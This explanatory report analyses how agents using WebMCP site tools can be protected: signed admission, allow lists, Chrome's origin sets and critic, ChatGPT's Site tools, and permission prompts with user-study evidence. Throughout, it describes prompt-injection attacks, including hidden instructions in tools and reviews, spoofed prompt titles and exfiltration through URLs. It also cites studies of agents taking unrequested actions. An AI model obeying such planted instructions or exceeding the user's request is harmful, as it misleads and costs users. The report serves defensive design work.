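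The large numbers add little, because the gate accepts only exact matches and a working version will refuse the 27,000th wrong name for the same reason as the first. The model also had no trusted signing key, so it had no realistic way to forge a statement. The smaller set of attacks was more useful because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied statements to hosts, and Metere then fixed that weakness. None of the tests measured how often an approved server misleads an agent or how well operators choose what to approve.

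In a live test with Gmail, the case that prompted the design, Enclawed let an approved tool through and refused an unapproved one. But Google publishes no clearance statement for its Gmail server, and Metere writes that public MCP servers generally don't publish one yet. For Gmail, Enclawed skips the eight checks and relies instead on a connector that it has signed itself and the closed list of tools.

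### Applying attested admission to websites

The statement would transfer easily to the open web. Fernhill could publish one at a fixed address on its site, and an agent could fetch it before reading any of the page's tools. But step 8 would have to become compulsory. Metere lets a statement omit its hosts because other protections inside an organisation can tie the statement to the right server. On the open web, a fraudster could copy a statement that names no hosts to fernhill-lamps.example.

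Choosing which signers to trust would be harder for an agent that serves the general public than for one used by a hospital. A hospital knows its suppliers and can add their keys by hand. A public agent would need signers who could vouch for millions of shops, and somebody would have to pay those signers to check the shops.

A single scale of clearance also works poorly for websites. A pharmacy needs the customer's prescriptions and a mortgage lender needs her salary, but neither needs both, so neither site should rank above the other. Metere's scheme for healthcare defines compartments such as mental health and genetics, but its admission check compares only ranks.

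Closed tool lists are based on the assumption that whoever runs the server supplies its tools. On Fernhill's page, the chat widget can register tools too. A list that contained `add_to_basket` would block a widget tool named `verify_delivery_address`, but it would allow the widget's own `add_to_basket` if the widget registered that name first. Somebody would also have to write the lists. That is feasible for Shopify's standard tools or for an employer's few dozen sites, but a shop like Fernhill, with its own tools, would probably never get a list.

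### Chrome's list for each task

Google's agent in Chrome uses a list of approved sites that lasts for one session and depends on the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this design, called Agent Origin Sets.

Say the customer asks the agent to compare lamps at three shops and put the one from Fernhill in her basket. A gating function, which receives no web content, decides which origins this task needs. The other two shops go into a read-only set. Fernhill goes into a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model any frames from other origins, such as advertisements. Before the agent visits a fourth shop, Chrome checks whether that shop is relevant to the task. Chrome also restricts web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones, because an attacker could trick the model into hiding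 private data in an address. As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version, with just the read-writable set.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each planned action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a summary of the action but not the page's text, so an instruction on the page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the agent makes a new plan. If vetoes continue, the agent can hand control back to the user.

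Relevance is a weak test of honesty, since a fraudulent lamp shop is just as relevant to buying a lamp as Fernhill. The origin sets are better at limiting damage. If a tool on Fernhill's page tells the agent to fetch the customer's email, the agent can't open her mailbox, because buying a lamp doesn't require it. But if she has shared her email with the agent during the same session, only the critic might keep it from Fernhill, because the sets permit Fernhill as a destination.

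It isn't clear how well this would work with WebMCP. Parker writes that Chrome sorts tool calls into those that read and those that write. The obvious way to classify a website's tool is by its `readOnlyHint`, which the site sets itself. The critic has a similar weakness. Chrome for Developers suggests that critics compare the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, but the site also writes the name, and misleading names eventually defeated the second model in the *WebMCP-Phalanx* tests. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries, but Parker gives no figures for how often the defences stop an attack.

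### ChatGPT's Site tools

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI added WebMCP support to the ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August 2026 under the name Site tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions no list of approved sites and no way for a site to apply. ChatGPT finds whatever tools the open page provides.

In ChatGPT's built-in browser, users control the list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT asks before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a more permissive setting, and that users can edit their allowed and blocked sites. OpenAI recommends that people use only websites they trust, which leaves users to make the hardest judgement, deciding which sites are trustworthy.

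Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT reviews each tool and the information it would receive before every call, and the user must separately confirm purchases and other sensitive actions. If a tool on Fernhill's page requests something from outside that page, such as a detail from her calendar, ChatGPT asks her to verify the request. According to OpenAI, text from a website can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take a sensitive action. OpenAI doesn't publish how often the reviews catch a bad call, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* notes that the reviews don't guarantee that a site is trustworthy.

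ChatGPT doesn't currently support tools that only embedded content provides. This excludes tools from an advertiser's frame, but also tools from an honest booking service's frame. If the booking company loaded its script directly into Fernhill's page instead, the tools would carry Fernhill's origin, and ChatGPT would presumably accept them. The rule may therefore give suppliers a reason to avoid frames, even though frames are the best way to tell which company provides each tool.

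OpenAI's software plays a larger part in approving sites in ChatGPT's separate cloud browser, which doesn't support Site tools. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes three approval settings. "Always ask" is the default. "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT accept a site after checking its relevance and risk. OpenAI discourages the third setting, "Always allow".

### Rules set by an employer

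An employer can use a much stricter list. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how administrators can block all websites by default and then allow particular origins. If two rules conflict, the block applies, and employees can't override it by approving the site themselves.

An administrator can remove restrictions by mistake with these settings. The system checks policies from top to bottom, and when a policy with the option "Stops after match" applies, the system skips those below it, including the general policy for the whole workspace. An administrator who gives the marketing team such a policy has to repeat the general restrictions in it, or they won't apply to the team. ServiceNow's *Configure allowed websites for adaptive desktop actions* describes a riskier default, in which agents may use every website until an administrator enters a list.

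Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes similar Chrome policies for allowing and blocking web addresses. In May 2026 that page still described the browsing agent as unavailable to managed users, but Google Cloud has announced it for eligible Workspace users in the United States.

Nahas argues in *The next steps on the Web and WebMCP* that an IT department can push one policy to 10,000 browsers but has no equivalent for a fleet of agents. OpenAI's and ServiceNow's settings partly fill this gap, but each covers only its own company's products, so an employer with agents from three companies must maintain three lists.

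These policies also apply to whole websites, not individual tools. OpenAI's rules have separate permissions for uploads, downloads and debugging, but an administrator can't use them to allow product search on Fernhill's site while blocking `add_to_basket`. Employers can at least restrict who connects custom MCP apps. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only a workspace's owners or administrators can add one, so employees can't connect an unvetted app by accident.

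Site tools weren't available in Enterprise or Edu workspaces at launch. By 19 November, OpenAI's guide for administrators no longer mentioned a general exclusion, but warned that permission to use the browser doesn't mean Site tools are available.

The February proposal would instead let sites choose which agents may call their tools. Alex Nahas wanted employers to be able to let their own browser extension use an internal site's tools while blocking the browser's built-in agent. According to the W3C minutes, Reilly Grant asked whether a browser's enterprise policy could do this. A list of allowed agents would keep unwanted agents from the site's data, but it would not protect agents against misleading tools.

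### Site reputation

A block list reverses the default, allowing a site until someone finds a reason to refuse it. Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people about phishing and malware, works this way. Chromium's source code from November 2025 blocks an agent from acting on a page that has a Safe Browsing warning pending. Chrome was experimenting with delaying some warnings until the user interacted with the page, so without this rule an agent might have started work before anyone saw the warning.

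Relying on a reputation service suits small shops like Fernhill, which don't have to apply to anyone. It does little against a fraudster who registered a domain this morning, because the service needs time or evidence to recognise a bad site. Services built to protect people may also miss a page that looks harmless but registers a tool with a hidden instruction, so Chrome runs a separate classifier that checks each page the agent sees for text aimed at the model. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

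### What a strict list costs

An accounts department might need thirty websites and lose little if its agent refuses the rest, but a shopper wants her agent to find shops she has never heard of. If her agent accepted only approved sites, a shop like Fernhill would have to convince every agent maker separately, and a new shop has no record to show them. A merchant on Shopify might be approved along with the platform, which would give independent shops a reason to move to it.

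Few companies would hold this power today. Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT and Codex, both from OpenAI, were the only consumer agents with native WebMCP support. If OpenAI refused Fernhill's tools, almost no other agents could use them. More competition among agents and more than one source of approval would both help. Metere argues that a common format would let any agent check the same statement, so a trade body or consumer group could vouch for small shops. Each agent maker would still decide whose keys to accept.

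Approval can also make a site a better target for intruders if agents hand over more data to approved sites. Metere's format has no way for a signer to withdraw a single statement. Only the signing key has an expiry date, so if the key expired early, every server approved with it would lose its approval. An operator can remove a compromised site from its own list, but other operators have to learn of the break-in themselves. Large sites pose a related problem, because approving a marketplace's origin approves the pages of all its sellers.

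A strict list is probably worth these drawbacks for a hospital or a bank's own staff. For a shopping agent, limits on each task combined with a block list look like the better choice.

### The five failures under an approved list

An approved list keeps out hidden instructions and false descriptions from sites that the operator has refused. This is an advantage over signatures and attribution, which do little against a dishonest author, but it depends on the operator's judgement of each site. On an accepted site, limits like Chrome's can reduce the harm from a hidden instruction by keeping the agent away from unrelated accounts. They don't help if `add_to_basket` secretly places an order, because all the harm happens on Fernhill's own site.

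A list of approved origins doesn't stop a third-party script in the main page from registering tools, and a closed list of tool names would block only tools whose names aren't on it.

Approved lists also let later changes through, because approval of a site or a tool's name remains valid when the tool's description changes. Metere leaves this problem to a separate monitor, which would in effect pin each tool's definition once the server is admitted.

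Any approved shop that publishes customer reviews can return contaminated output. If a review contains an instruction to send the customer's address to another website, Chrome's origin limits could block the agent from visiting that site, but they would not block an instruction to add a third lamp to the basket.

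## Permission prompts: who asks, when, and what the user is shown

If the agent had asked the customer before adding a third lamp to her basket, she could have refused. A permission prompt lets her refuse even if nobody has reviewed, signed or approved the tool. WebMCP doesn't define a permission prompt, so for now the shop and the agent each decide whether to ask.

Suppose Fernhill also offers a tool called `place_order`, which buys everything in the basket with the customer's stored card. Anyone who designs a permission prompt for it has to decide who asks the customer, when, and what she sees.

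### Who asks

Fernhill knows the most about the purchase, including the delivery charge and the total. The April copy of the draft, *WebMCP*, had a function called `requestUserInteraction()` with which a tool could pause and consult the user. Fernhill could have used it like this:

```
execute: async ({ basketId }, client) => {
  const agreed = await client.requestUserInteraction(
    async () => showOrderPage(basketId)
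  );
  if (!agreed) return "The customer declined the order.";
  return await shop.buy(basketId);
}
```

*WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) describes the function as a way for tools to ask the browser to get the user's confirmation. However, the prompt comes from `showOrderPage`, which is Fernhill's own code, not the browser's. Fernhill writes the question, displays it and receives the answer. A dishonest shop could write a `showOrderPage` that returns "yes" without showing anything.

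When a page asks the user for permission, the page handles the interaction and the agent gets only the final result, Brandon Walderman explained in May, according to the W3C minutes. The site can't be sure that a person answered. Dominic Farolino told the W3C TAG in August that the API can't verify whether a human is driving the browser, so an agent that can click might press the confirmation button itself. At the May meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla wanted a guarantee that the user would always see the question. He also worried about abusive sites that ask repeatedly.

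The browser could show the permission prompt instead. It can stop a call before Fernhill's function runs and display the prompt in a window that the page can't alter. But it can't determine what `place_order` will do, and if the agent is an extension, the browser may not have access to the customer's request.

Some agents could also bypass a browser's prompt. James Garbutt pointed out in December 2025 that an agent can already inject its own script into a page, and that a well-intentioned community MCP server could do the same. According to the W3C minutes, Walderman replied that the prompt would protect people using an ordinary browser, few of whom would do such things. He accepted that an extension might skip the consent check.

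Only the agent has the customer's request, so it can point out that the customer wanted two lamps and the basket holds three. Chrome for Developers advises agent builders to confirm actions with the user, and ChatGPT already does so for purchases. But the model that decides whether to ask has also read the site's text, which may tell it not to. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore trigger the prompt. For `place_order`, this code could be in the agent or the browser. A prompt from Fernhill is also useful, but it can't protect the customer from Fernhill itself.

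#### Double prompting

If all three ask, the customer answers the same question three times. In May, Victor Huang objected to pushing developers towards `requestUserInteraction()`, because a user may feel she has already made her decision with the agent.

Farolino suggested that a site declare the interaction when it registers the tool, instead of leaving it inside the function. An agent would then know in advance that Fernhill was going to ask the customer, and could leave the question to the shop. This works only if the shop does ask. An agent could also tell Fernhill that the customer has agreed, but Fernhill would have only the agent's word for it. The browser is in a better position to remove the duplicate prompt, since it could ask once and pass the answer to both the agent and the shop.

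### The replacement for `requestUserInteraction()`

In June, Walderman proposed a new function, `requestUserInput()`, in *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026). It has three modes:

- `interactive`: Fernhill shows its own order page, as before.
- `form`: Fernhill lists the information it needs, and the agent puts the questions to the customer.
- `url`: The agent sends the customer to a web address, for example to log in or pay.

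The last two modes come from MCP and would help when the browser runs on a remote machine. In Cloudflare's hotel demonstration, for example, the button that confirms a booking is in a browser on Cloudflare's computers. According to Cloudflare, the user has to look up the session's ID and open a live view to press it.

Alex Nahas said that MCP lets servers question users in this way so that passwords stay out of the agent's context. Walderman added that a form keeps the answers from the language model but not from the agent's other software, whereas a web address can keep them from both. Farolino was sceptical of these modes, partly because a tool can already open another page. According to the W3C minutes, the group agreed on 11 June to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the others. It hadn't worked out how an agent running inside the page would learn that a tool was waiting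 for the user.

Walderman's proposal again left the steps as a "TODO". Farolino didn't want more unfinished interfaces in the draft, and he agreed to remove the old function until its replacement was ready. Chrome for Developers' advice for site owners, updated on 1 September, still lists `requestUserInteraction()` as part of the draft. Developers would be unwise to rely on either version. The mode that the group agreed to specify also lets the shop control the permission question.

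### When the prompt appears

Suppose the customer's agent compares lamps at three shops, each with ten tools. It makes four searches at each shop, then calls `add_to_basket` and `place_order` at Fernhill. The number of prompts depends heavily on the rule:

| When the prompt appears | Prompts | What the customer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| As each tool registers | 30 | The description, but not whether the agent will need the tool |
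| At the agent's first use of each site | 3 | The site's name and reputation |
| Before every call | 14 | The tool and the data it will receive |
| Before calls to tools not marked read-only | 2 | The same, if the labels are honest |
| Before calls to tools marked consequential | 1 | The purchase, if the labels are honest |
| Once for the whole task | 1 | Her own instructions, but not yet the final price |

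Asking for permission when a site registers its tools would stop unwanted tools before the model reads them. A site could group its tools into one request, so the user might see 3 prompts instead of 30. In December, Huang sketched a similar browser prompt, like those for existing permissions but more detailed, depending on how many tools the site requested and which ones. But sites mostly supply tools while the page runs, so a tool that appeared after a search would either need another prompt or be allowed under the first approval.

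Asking at first use is less tiring. The software company Bug0 says in a guide that browsers ask for consent to each pair of site and agent, so a user might approve "Gmail + Claude" once without approving every other agent. Bug0 describes this as part of WebMCP, but the registration steps in the April and May versions of the draft include no such prompt. The browser would also have to know which agent was calling. In February 2026, Paola Di Maio, a participant in the community group, wrote that its members were still debating how a tool could know this and what authority the agent had.

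Approving the pair of Fernhill and ChatGPT would cover both product search and `place_order`, as well as any tools that the chat widget registers later. Similarly, restricting an agent to certain domains doesn't "prevent a page from lying about a tool's effects", according to the documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents control a browser.

Asking the customer once to approve a whole task lets her set limits, such as two lamps for at most £90, before any shop can influence her. These limits restrain the agent well, but they don't stop a shop from charging £120 for an order placed at £85.

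#### The shop decides whether she is asked

For purchases, it seems best to prompt the customer before each consequential call, when there is something definite to approve, though somebody has to decide which calls are consequential.

Chrome's advice leaves much of this decision to the site. Agents should assume that a tool changes something unless the description or `readOnlyHint` supplied by the site clearly indicates otherwise.

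This is circular, because the customer needs the question in case Fernhill is lying about `place_order`, yet Fernhill's own label can switch the question off. Under Chrome's advice, a description such as "Shows the total for this basket and changes nothing" could switch it off even without the label.

An agent can avoid this circularity by letting labels add prompts but never remove them. The customer in the example above would then answer 14 prompts instead of 2, and 12 of the 14 would be for harmless searches. A reasonable compromise is to trust `readOnlyHint` only on sites that the agent's operator has approved. On other sites, the agent could run its searches in a signed-out window, where a mislabelled tool couldn't charge a stored card.

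Even honest authors may disagree about the labels. In the group's May discussion, Johann Hofmann argued that people like to explore software by trying things and undoing them, and that agents should be able to do the same. Drafting an email is reversible, unlike sending it, but he wasn't sure whether a calendar invitation that goes to other people is. Huang thought authors might apply "consequential" too loosely.

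Farolino wondered whether a tool's description could explain such details. Hofmann disagreed because he wanted labels that ordinary software could act on without trusting the model, for example by hiding certain tools from it. He also wanted simple agents made without a large company's resources to be able to follow the rules. The group resolved only to identify use cases. By September, Chrome's documentation was recommending `consequentialHint`.

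### What the prompt shows

The site's own words are the easiest for the customer to read. For example, "Place order" is clearer than `{"basketId":"7719"}`. But if a browser shows those words in its own window, an attacker can write text that users may trust as if it came from the browser. The group discussed this danger under issue 44, on permissions.

The draft's optional title field would make this easy, because the April text says that browsers may display a tool's title in their own interface. The title can contain spaces and angle brackets, which the draft forbids in a tool's name. The draft would therefore reject Huang's example of a weather tool with an instruction written into its name, but a fraudulent shop could give its purchase tool the title "Chrome security check: choose Allow to continue".

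Browsers had this problem before, when they displayed a site's own message to people trying to leave a page. Scam sites used these messages to frighten people into staying. Firefox switched to fixed wording in 2011 and Chrome in 2016.

A prompt that shows the arguments doesn't rely on the site's wording, and the browser can be certain of the arguments because it delivers them. This works well for spotting a stock checker that is about to receive a home address. It works less well for a purchase, because the customer can't tell from the number 7719 what she is buying, and the arguments may not include the price.

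The browser or agent could instead write a summary. If a language model writes it, the site's text can influence the summary too. A fixed template is safer but can contain only what the software knows. For `place_order`, a prompt could combine the three kinds of information and keep them visibly apart:

```
Your agent wants to use a tool on fernhill.example

  The site calls it:   "Place order"
  It will receive:     basket number, phone number
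  You asked for:       2 green desk lamps, up to £90

  [ Don't allow ]      [ Allow once ]
```

Only the words in quotation marks come from the shop, and the browser could limit their length. The second line gives the customer a chance to ask why Fernhill needs her phone number. The third line comes from her own request, so the shop can't rewrite it. The prompt still can't guarantee that Fernhill will charge £90 or less.

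### Issue 44 and the missing permission layer

Khushal Sagar opened issue 44, "Managing action specific permissions", to discuss actions that would probably always need the user's consent, such as destructive ones. At W3C's annual meeting in November 2025, the community group decided that it first needed a threat model. The next discussion was meant to evaluate "the role of browser mediated consent for tool execution", according to the agenda W3C published on 5 December.

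This order was sensible because a prompt meant to protect the user from the shop can't rely on the shop's own words, though it can quote them if the danger is a confused agent. But according to the W3C minutes, the threat model was still a draft on 20 August 2026, more than two months after Chrome announced its public trial.

Also at the December meeting, Hofmann said that the specification could require consent with a "MUST", the word that web standards use for compulsory behaviour. He didn't think it should prescribe what the prompt looks like, which web specifications don't normally do, and he wanted to avoid giving sites anything to abuse. Such a rule would require agents that follow the specification to make sure the user is asked, but it wouldn't ensure that the prompt was a good one.

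On 1 September 2026, Chrome's documentation still described consent management as an ongoing discussion. Later that month, Marcos Cáceres told the TAG that the permission layer was missing. Luke Warlow suggested encouraging WebMCP's developers to keep within the web's existing permission model. The TAG's interim comment of 26 October doesn't propose a permission design, and nobody appears to have published a complete one by early December.

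### How browsers ask about cameras, location and payments

When a website requests access to a camera, the browser shows the user a permission prompt in its own window, with its own wording and the site's address. The site can explain the request on the page but can't edit the prompt. If the user refuses, the site gets no video. Location works much the same way. The browser may remember the user's answer for that site or show the prompt again on a later visit.

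A browser can enforce these choices because it controls access to the camera. It doesn't control Fernhill's order system. If the customer refuses `place_order`, the browser can block the call, but the shop's own code could still send the order while she is signed in. Refusing to share data that the agent holds, such as her phone number, is more like refusing camera access, because Fernhill doesn't get the number from the agent if the agent obeys her.

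Deciding when to prompt is also harder with agents. In December 2024, Cáceres posted a summary, which he credited to ChatGPT, of a debate about whether permission prompts should appear only after a user action, such as clicking a button. Many browsers already wait for such an action, because a click suggests that the user wants the feature. But an agent can call a tool without a click. The nearest equivalent is the customer's request to the agent, and "find me a lamp" is weak evidence that she wants to buy one now.

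Payments are a closer comparison to `place_order`. Through the Payment Request API, a shop can pass the total to the browser, and the browser or a payment app such as Apple Pay asks the customer to approve it. With a newer feature, Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser shows the shop's name, the card and the amount, and the customer's device signs those details. The bank can then compare what the customer approved with what the shop is trying to charge.

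No other prompt in this section has that last step. A WebMCP prompt records what the customer agreed to, but nothing connects her answer to the charge. An order paid with a stored card can skip the payment prompt, so the protection would depend on banks or shops requiring the prompt for orders that agents place. That requirement would be worth having even without WebMCP, since an agent can also press Fernhill's ordinary "Buy" button.

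### Prompts and the five failures

A prompt is most likely to work against contaminated output when the planted instruction leads to a visible action. The customer can refuse the third lamp without knowing that a product review caused it. She can also notice the effect of a hidden instruction if the prompt lists the data that a tool will receive, because a stock check doesn't need her home address. In both cases the model has already read the malicious text, so the prompt can only stop what the model does next.

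A false description is much harder to catch, because even a trustworthy browser may show it to the user. If a site describes `place_order` as a tool that shows the total, the customer will probably allow it, and its arguments may look normal.

A third-party tool in the main page would appear under Fernhill's address, so the prompt would give the customer no reason to suspect the chat widget. If she approved the site once, she also won't notice later changes to the tool. An agent that had pinned the earlier definition could show her the old and new descriptions side by side, but she would then have to decide whether the difference matters.

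## Do people's approvals catch bad tools?

A permission prompt protects the Fernhill customer only if she refuses harmful requests. There appear to be no published tests of whether people do this with WebMCP tools, so the evidence comes from phone apps, browser warnings and agents that use other kinds of tool.

### Older studies of prompts and warnings

Android once listed an app's permissions on a screen just before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and, in a laboratory, interviewed another 25 and watched them install an app. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed.

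However, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing app reviews. This makes sense for an app that shows all its users the same list of permissions. But Fernhill can offer each visitor different tools, and a customer who refuses one has no obvious place to warn other customers.

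People took browser warnings more seriously. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome on 25.4 million warnings that users could choose to ignore. The table shows how often people continued to the site anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

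These warnings filled the page and appeared only when the browser detected a possible problem. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes by site owners. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could save the user's decision. Repetition may have made Chrome's users less attentive, but it also affects the measured click-through rate. Someone who avoids one faulty site and visits another nine times clicks through 90% of the warnings they see in Chrome and 50% in Firefox.

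A prompt for `place_order` is a weaker signal than a malware warning because it appears for both honest and dishonest shops. People might ignore even a real warning if the danger came from Fernhill's chat widget. Chrome showed its malware warning when an otherwise honest site loaded something from a malicious domain, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that people disbelieved warnings about sites they trusted.

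A prompt could also show a verified company name, but there is good evidence that this would change little. Browsers used to display a company's legal name next to its web address if a certificate authority had verified the name. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid this name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of browsers. Both groups submitted forms and filled in saved card details about equally often. Among the 20 most visited sites with such names, only one had a statistically reliable drop in visits.

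The sites in that experiment were genuine, so it doesn't show how people would react to a fake shop with an odd address. Thompson and colleagues separately surveyed 1,242 people and showed some of them a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country next to the company's name. At most 8% of any group noticed, so adding "Signed by Fernhill Ltd" to a prompt would probably protect few customers. It would be better for the agent to check the signature itself and interrupt the customer only if the check fails.

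### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to "approval fatigue".

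The approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve 99.9%, while someone who never read the prompts would approve 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% could be refusing every harmful request and some harmless ones, or only harmless ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine.

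It also notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They don't approve everything without reading it. But a plan gives a programmer more to disagree with, such as how a feature should work, so the comparison doesn't show that people overlook dangerous commands.

Users approve 97% of requests, so a prompt rarely changes what happens. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

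To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with habituation, the tendency to stop responding to something that appears repeatedly. It may also be partly because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

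The automatic check, a classifier that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had refused. Both let 110 through. A classifier might do much worse with website tools, because a call to `place_order` reveals less about its effect than a command that deletes a folder.

### Experiments with actions the user didn't want

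The Fernhill customer is trying to buy a lamp and isn't looking for attacks. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people in a similar position. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's recommendation. Although 75.3% of participants felt confident they could spot the risks of AI, only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly.

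This experiment measured whether people noticed that something was wrong, which is harder than refusing a request that describes the harmful action. People do better when a study asks them to supervise the agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

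One group of participants reviewed each action and approved or refused it. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| | Asked about every action | Model filtered the prompts | Participant set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
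| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Not every approval was an oversight. Among participants asked about every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the extra help. Without that action, this group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

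In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied how the contents of an approval prompt affect people's decisions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name.

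Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The "consequence statement" in the last row added a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
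| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step may have helped too, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The better prompts also made people refuse slightly more harmless requests. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on how several earlier steps connected, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the consequence statement.

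In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of harmful requests even with the short description, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The studies differ in many ways, but an important one is that half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, while Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command. A customer who encounters a bad tool once a year is more like Anthropic's testers.

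### A worked example with 1,000 calls

Suppose the Fernhill customer's agent makes 1,000 tool calls over several months, including 50 purchases. Twenty of the calls are harmful. Ten are unwanted purchases, and ten send a shop personal data it doesn't need. If the agent asks about every call, the customer gets used to approving and catches 5% of the harmful calls. If it asks only about purchases, she pays more attention and catches 20% of the harmful purchases. In both cases, she mistakenly refuses 2% of harmless requests.

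All these numbers are invented, though the two catch rates are close to the late and early rates in Anthropic's test. The times in the table use the 16-second median for the short description in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

| | Ask about every call | Ask only about purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful calls among them | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful calls stopped | 1 | 2 |
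| Harmful calls that go ahead | 19 | 18 |
| Harmless calls refused | About 20 | About 1 |
| Time spent on prompts | About 4.5 hours | About 14 minutes |

Fewer prompts stop more harm here because her catch rate quadruples, while the number of harmful calls she judges only halves. If her attention didn't decline, and she caught 20% in both cases, asking about every call would stop four harmful calls instead of two. The better policy therefore depends on how quickly people tire of prompts and on how much of the harm comes from purchases.

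The benefit of asking only about purchases also depends on the agent recognising them. If six of the ten unwanted purchases come from tools that hide what they do, such as an `add_to_basket` tool that secretly places an order, the agent doesn't ask about those six. The customer then judges only four harmful purchases and stops 0.8 on average, slightly fewer than if the agent asked about everything. Most of the harmful calls go ahead under either policy.

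### Ways to make approvals work better

Prompts can still be useful. People heeded most of the malware warnings in the browser study, and better information reduced harmful approvals in the invoice experiment. Several changes could help make an agent's prompts effective too.

Showing people fewer prompts, the obvious response to fatigue, isn't enough on its own. When a model filtered the prompts in Yan's study, people approved slightly more unrequested actions than those who saw all 18, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts are also probably too few to cause much fatigue.

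The participants who set rules saw fewer prompts than those asked about everything, but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. The simulated day never required the agent to read private data, so choosing "never" for that category wouldn't have interfered with its work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan doesn't claim that the rules caused the higher approval rate, since this group saw prompts only in the categories they had set to "ask". But the result suggests that users need help writing narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person but asking about new recipients.

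An approval prompt could show the real effect of an action. For example, the agent could warn the customer that Fernhill is about to receive a phone number it found in her email. Her own software can track where the number came from. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that does this kind of tracking, and let it block actions automatically. In tests with two language models, it reduced the harmful actions carried out from 110 to 13 in 240 runs with malicious content. But the monitor relies on a complete record of what each tool does, and the customer's computer has no such record for Fernhill's server.

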